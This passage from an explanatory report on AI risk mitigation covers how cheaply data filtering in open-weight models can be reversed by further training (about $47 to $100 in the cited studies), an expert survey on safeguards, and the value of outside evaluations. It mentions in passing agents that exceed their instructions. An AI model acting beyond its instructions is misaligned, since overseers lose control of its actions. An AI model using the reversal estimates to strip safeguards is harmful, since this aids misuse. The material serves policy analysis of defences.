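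But further training on the missing proteins restored the lost performance. For the largest model, this took an estimated 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip and cost $47 to $79. Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100. That figure is the price of a training run about as long as the ones in that paper. But *Deep Ignorance* reports that the filtered models still resisted such runs, so a full reversal could cost more.

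Computing power may be an attacker's smallest expense. An attacker also needs suitable data and some skill in training models. O'Brien and colleagues note that the dataset they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to create. Filtering may therefore stop a novice who cannot collect the data, but it would do little to stop an organised group that already has it. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) had also warned policymakers that leaving out dangerous data may not be a durable safeguard for biological models.

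Researchers are trying to make the missing knowledge harder to restore. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text from a model's training data and also suppressed medical knowledge during training. Restoring a model with 1 billion parameters to the level of an unfiltered one then took more than 20 times as much medical text as it did after filtering alone. This is a large improvement, but a twentyfold increase in the cost of undoing the filtering in the protein experiment would bring it to only about $1,600.

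Filtering is therefore useful for open-weight models mainly because few alternatives remain. For a closed model, filtering could limit the damage when somebody gets past the classifiers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could train a model without the dangerous knowledge and connect it to a separate database containing that knowledge only for trusted users.

### What experts thought in 2024

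For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts whether each of 27 measures would reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, weapons and other serious threats to public health, and discrimination.

| Measure | Experts who thought it would be effective, depending on the risk |
|---|---|
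| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessments before release | 70–86% |
| Outside audits before release | 62–87% |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 66–75% |
| Input and output filtering | 51–84% |

Almost two-thirds of the experts included outside audits among the ten measures they thought would work best together. These choices come closer to measuring usefulness in combination than the separate ratings do, but they don't show how much risk the experts expected audits to remove.

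The researchers asked survey respondents to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator supervised it. Real audits rarely meet all these conditions. The researchers contacted 303 experts, and only a quarter completed the survey. About 80% of those were from academia or non-profits and only 8% from industry, so the results may understate the practical difficulties.

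Uuk and colleagues ran the survey in summer 2024, and there is now better evidence on several of the measures. Experiments since 2025 have shown that classifiers can stop many attacks that refusal training misses, which supports the experts' favourable view of filtering. More experts called customer checks infeasible than any other measure, though only 9% did so. Anthropic and OpenAI have since introduced vetted access, so checks are possible for some users, but it is still unknown how well they keep out impostors.

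Another 8% doubted that developers could reliably remove specific knowledge from a trained model. Later work has mostly supported that doubt, since filtering the data before training has longer-lasting effects than removing knowledge afterward, and even those effects can be easy to undo. The survey gives much less guidance on agents that exceed their instructions, because none of its four risk categories specifically covered them.

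The experts' support for outside audits has held up well in one respect, because outsiders have since found faults that several developers had missed. But the survey assumed that somebody would reliably act on the results, which later experience does not support.

### Is outside evaluation a layer?

An outside evaluation can reduce risk by finding a weakness that several layers share, but only if someone fixes it, because the evaluation itself does not block requests or restrain agents.

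In the earlier chatbot example, about 1.6% of harmful requests got through when all three layers shared one weakness. Adding a fourth layer with the same weakness reduced that share to 1.06%, while repairing the shared weakness instead would reduce it to 0.6%.

An evaluation may miss the weakness, or the developer may not repair it. On these figures, the evaluation would reduce risk more than the fourth layer would, on average, if the chance of both finding and repairing the weakness was above 54%. If the developer already had four layers and was considering a similar fifth, that chance would only need to be above about 5%. Outside tests therefore become more valuable relative to extra layers as a developer adds safeguards that can all fail in the same way.

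The example assumes that the layers share only one weakness and that fixing it creates no new problem. It also leaves out the downsides of the evaluation, including the risk that details of an attack leak. An evaluation reduces risk only if someone acts on it, and the Belfer Center's study found that companies rarely document an adequate response to serious findings.

Timing matters most for open-weight models, because if an evaluator finds a serious weakness after the weights are public, the developer cannot repair the copies people have already downloaded. Bengio and colleagues suggest giving auditors full access before release, or releasing a model to progressively larger groups.
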